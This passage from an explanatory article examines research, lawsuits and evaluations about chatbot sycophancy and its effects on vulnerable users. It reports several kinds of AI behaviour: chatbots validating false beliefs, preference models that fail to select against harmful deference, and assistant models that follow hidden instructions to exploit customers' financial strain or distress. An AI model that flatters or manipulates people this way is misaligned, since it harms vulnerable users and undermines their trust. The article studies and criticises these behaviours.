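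The researchers also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. In cases where the harm seemed to have happened, approval was still above average if users had adopted false beliefs. It was well below average if they had apparently acted against their values or accepted someone else's moral judgement, often because they had expressed regret.

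This difference fits the explanation above. People can mark down an answer when they realise it has hurt them, but someone who has adopted a false belief usually thinks the chatbot was right. Some of the users in the study had ended relationships or lost money because of beliefs the chatbot had validated, and most expressed no regret.

The comparison sorted conversations by type of risk, not by whether the user was vulnerable, so it does not establish that approval reverses for vulnerable people in particular. The classifier also made mistakes. Users chose whether to leave a rating, and each rating applied to a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

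Sharma and colleagues then tested a preference model (another name for a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite harmful deference, generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the preference model to choose among them. This selection neither reduced nor substantially increased the share of answers that encouraged such deference. The preference model therefore favoured these answers less than the users' ratings would suggest, but it did not reliably select against them. The comparison is rough because the test used artificial prompts and a noisy automated grader.

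Checking a chatbot's facts would not necessarily prevent the problem. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a perfectly rational user whom a sycophantic chatbot can lead into a delusion even if it states only facts, by selecting those that support the delusion. Suppose a user thinks a false belief has a 10% chance of being true, and each supporting fact is twice as likely if the belief is true as if it is false. After five such facts, a user who takes them for a fair sample will put the chance at 78%. Five equally strong facts against the belief would bring it back to 10%, but the user may approve less of a chatbot that mentions them.

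Newer models can also use signs of vulnerability without any training on user ratings. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 15 models act as a company's customer assistant, with a hidden instruction to promote an option they would not otherwise recommend. In one case, an assistant that had always recommended a $420 refund told a customer short of money to take a $150 voucher, and gave the lack of money as the reason. Twelve of the models used customers' distress or financial strain in this way.

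Jiang and colleagues isolated the effect of vulnerability by comparing each message with one that differed by a single sentence, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." Across the nine open models, mentioning financial strain raised the rate at which assistants exploited the customer's situation by 10.4 percentage points more than the matching message did. For distress, the difference was 6.7 points. Customers who said they had nobody to talk to were exploited no more often, and those who said they knew little about the subject were exploited less often. The study shows that one sentence about a person's circumstances can change how a model treats them, but it does not show that approval ratings taught the models to do this, because they were following a company's instruction.

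### What the lawsuits allege

In October 2026, eight American states sued OpenAI. Florida had filed a similar suit in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. According to the suits, its products encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. The suits also cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. Four people filed private suits on the same day as the states, with lawyers who had already brought a dozen others.

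Several private cases concern people who were already vulnerable. *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports a claim that ChatGPT stoked the religious delusions of an Alabama woman who later killed herself. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a man with bipolar disorder who says the chatbot deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports another suit, in which a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death.

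The public evidence supports only some of what these allegations imply. OpenAI has admitted that it released a sycophantic model and that user ratings probably contributed to the sycophancy, but not that it intended to create dependency. Its account does not connect the April update to any individual's death. A court could accept the states' main charge without deciding how the training worked.

Studies of chat logs support the narrower claim that chatbots have reinforced delusions. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that the chatbots were highly sycophantic and often responded badly to people in crisis. Every user in the study had met a chatbot that professed affection and misrepresented its sentience or abilities. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed more than 390,000 messages from 19 people's conversations and found results consistent with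 a feedback loop in which the person and the chatbot amplified each other's false beliefs. The strongest influence was the chatbot's own earlier messages, which suggests that a delusion can persist in a long conversation even when the user adds little to it.

Both studies examined conversations that already involved delusions, so they cannot show how often chatbots cause them. *The Dynamics of Delusion* states that it is unclear whether the chatbots' behaviour affected how the episodes developed. Neither study traces the behaviour to a particular reward.

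### Users in distress, and newer tests

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many people show signs of serious distress in a given week. The approximate numbers in the last column are based on a figure of 800 million weekly users from the same month, cited by Sharma and colleagues.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
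|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI warns that such conversations are hard to detect and that small changes in method could alter the estimates considerably. When a condition is this rare, even an accurate detector can flag more people without it than with it. The figures are not diagnoses, and they do not measure harm from the chatbot or how these users rate its answers. Some people belong in more than one row, so by these estimates the three groups together make up at most 0.37% of users, well below the 2% in the simulation. They would hardly change an average over all users, although they may number in the millions, since ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental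 health-related work* (2026).

In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models. It also worked with more than 170 clinicians, some of whom wrote ideal answers or rated the chatbot's responses. Their answers and ratings provide labels from people outside the conversation, who are less likely to share the user's delusion or dependence.

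OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5 raised the share of responses that met its standards from 27% to 92% in difficult conversations about mental health, and from 50% to 97% in conversations about emotional reliance. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers across the categories. But OpenAI chose the standards and the test conversations, and the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. The tests measured the quality of answers, not what happened to users, and OpenAI has since released newer models.

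*DelusionEval* (2026) argues that tests should use long, realistic conversations with vulnerable people, because general collections of chat logs do not cover them. This would address the weakness Williams and colleagues found in the sycophancy benchmarks. Jiang and colleagues' results show how much current models can differ on such tests, although they measured obedience to a hidden commercial goal, which is related to sycophancy but not the same thing. When told to promote a company's preferred option, Google's Gemini models did so in 86.5% to 91.4% of replies, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol did so in 2.1% or fewer.

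Jiang and colleagues trained automated detectors to recognise exploitative sales pitches from the reply alone. These detectors were 79% accurate, while language models without special training averaged at most 62%. The detectors did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training data, so a developer would still need to know which groups to look for.

Recognising vulnerable users is useful if the reward reflects their welfare. A chatbot has to notice signs of suicidal intent before it can direct someone to a crisis line, and OpenAI trains its models to do so. If the reward is approval instead, the same ability makes it possible to target vulnerable users. OpenAI's 2025 promise to weight long-term satisfaction could help people who later regret following a chatbot's advice. It would do less for those who continue to believe the chatbot, since they may stay satisfied as long as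 the delusion lasts.
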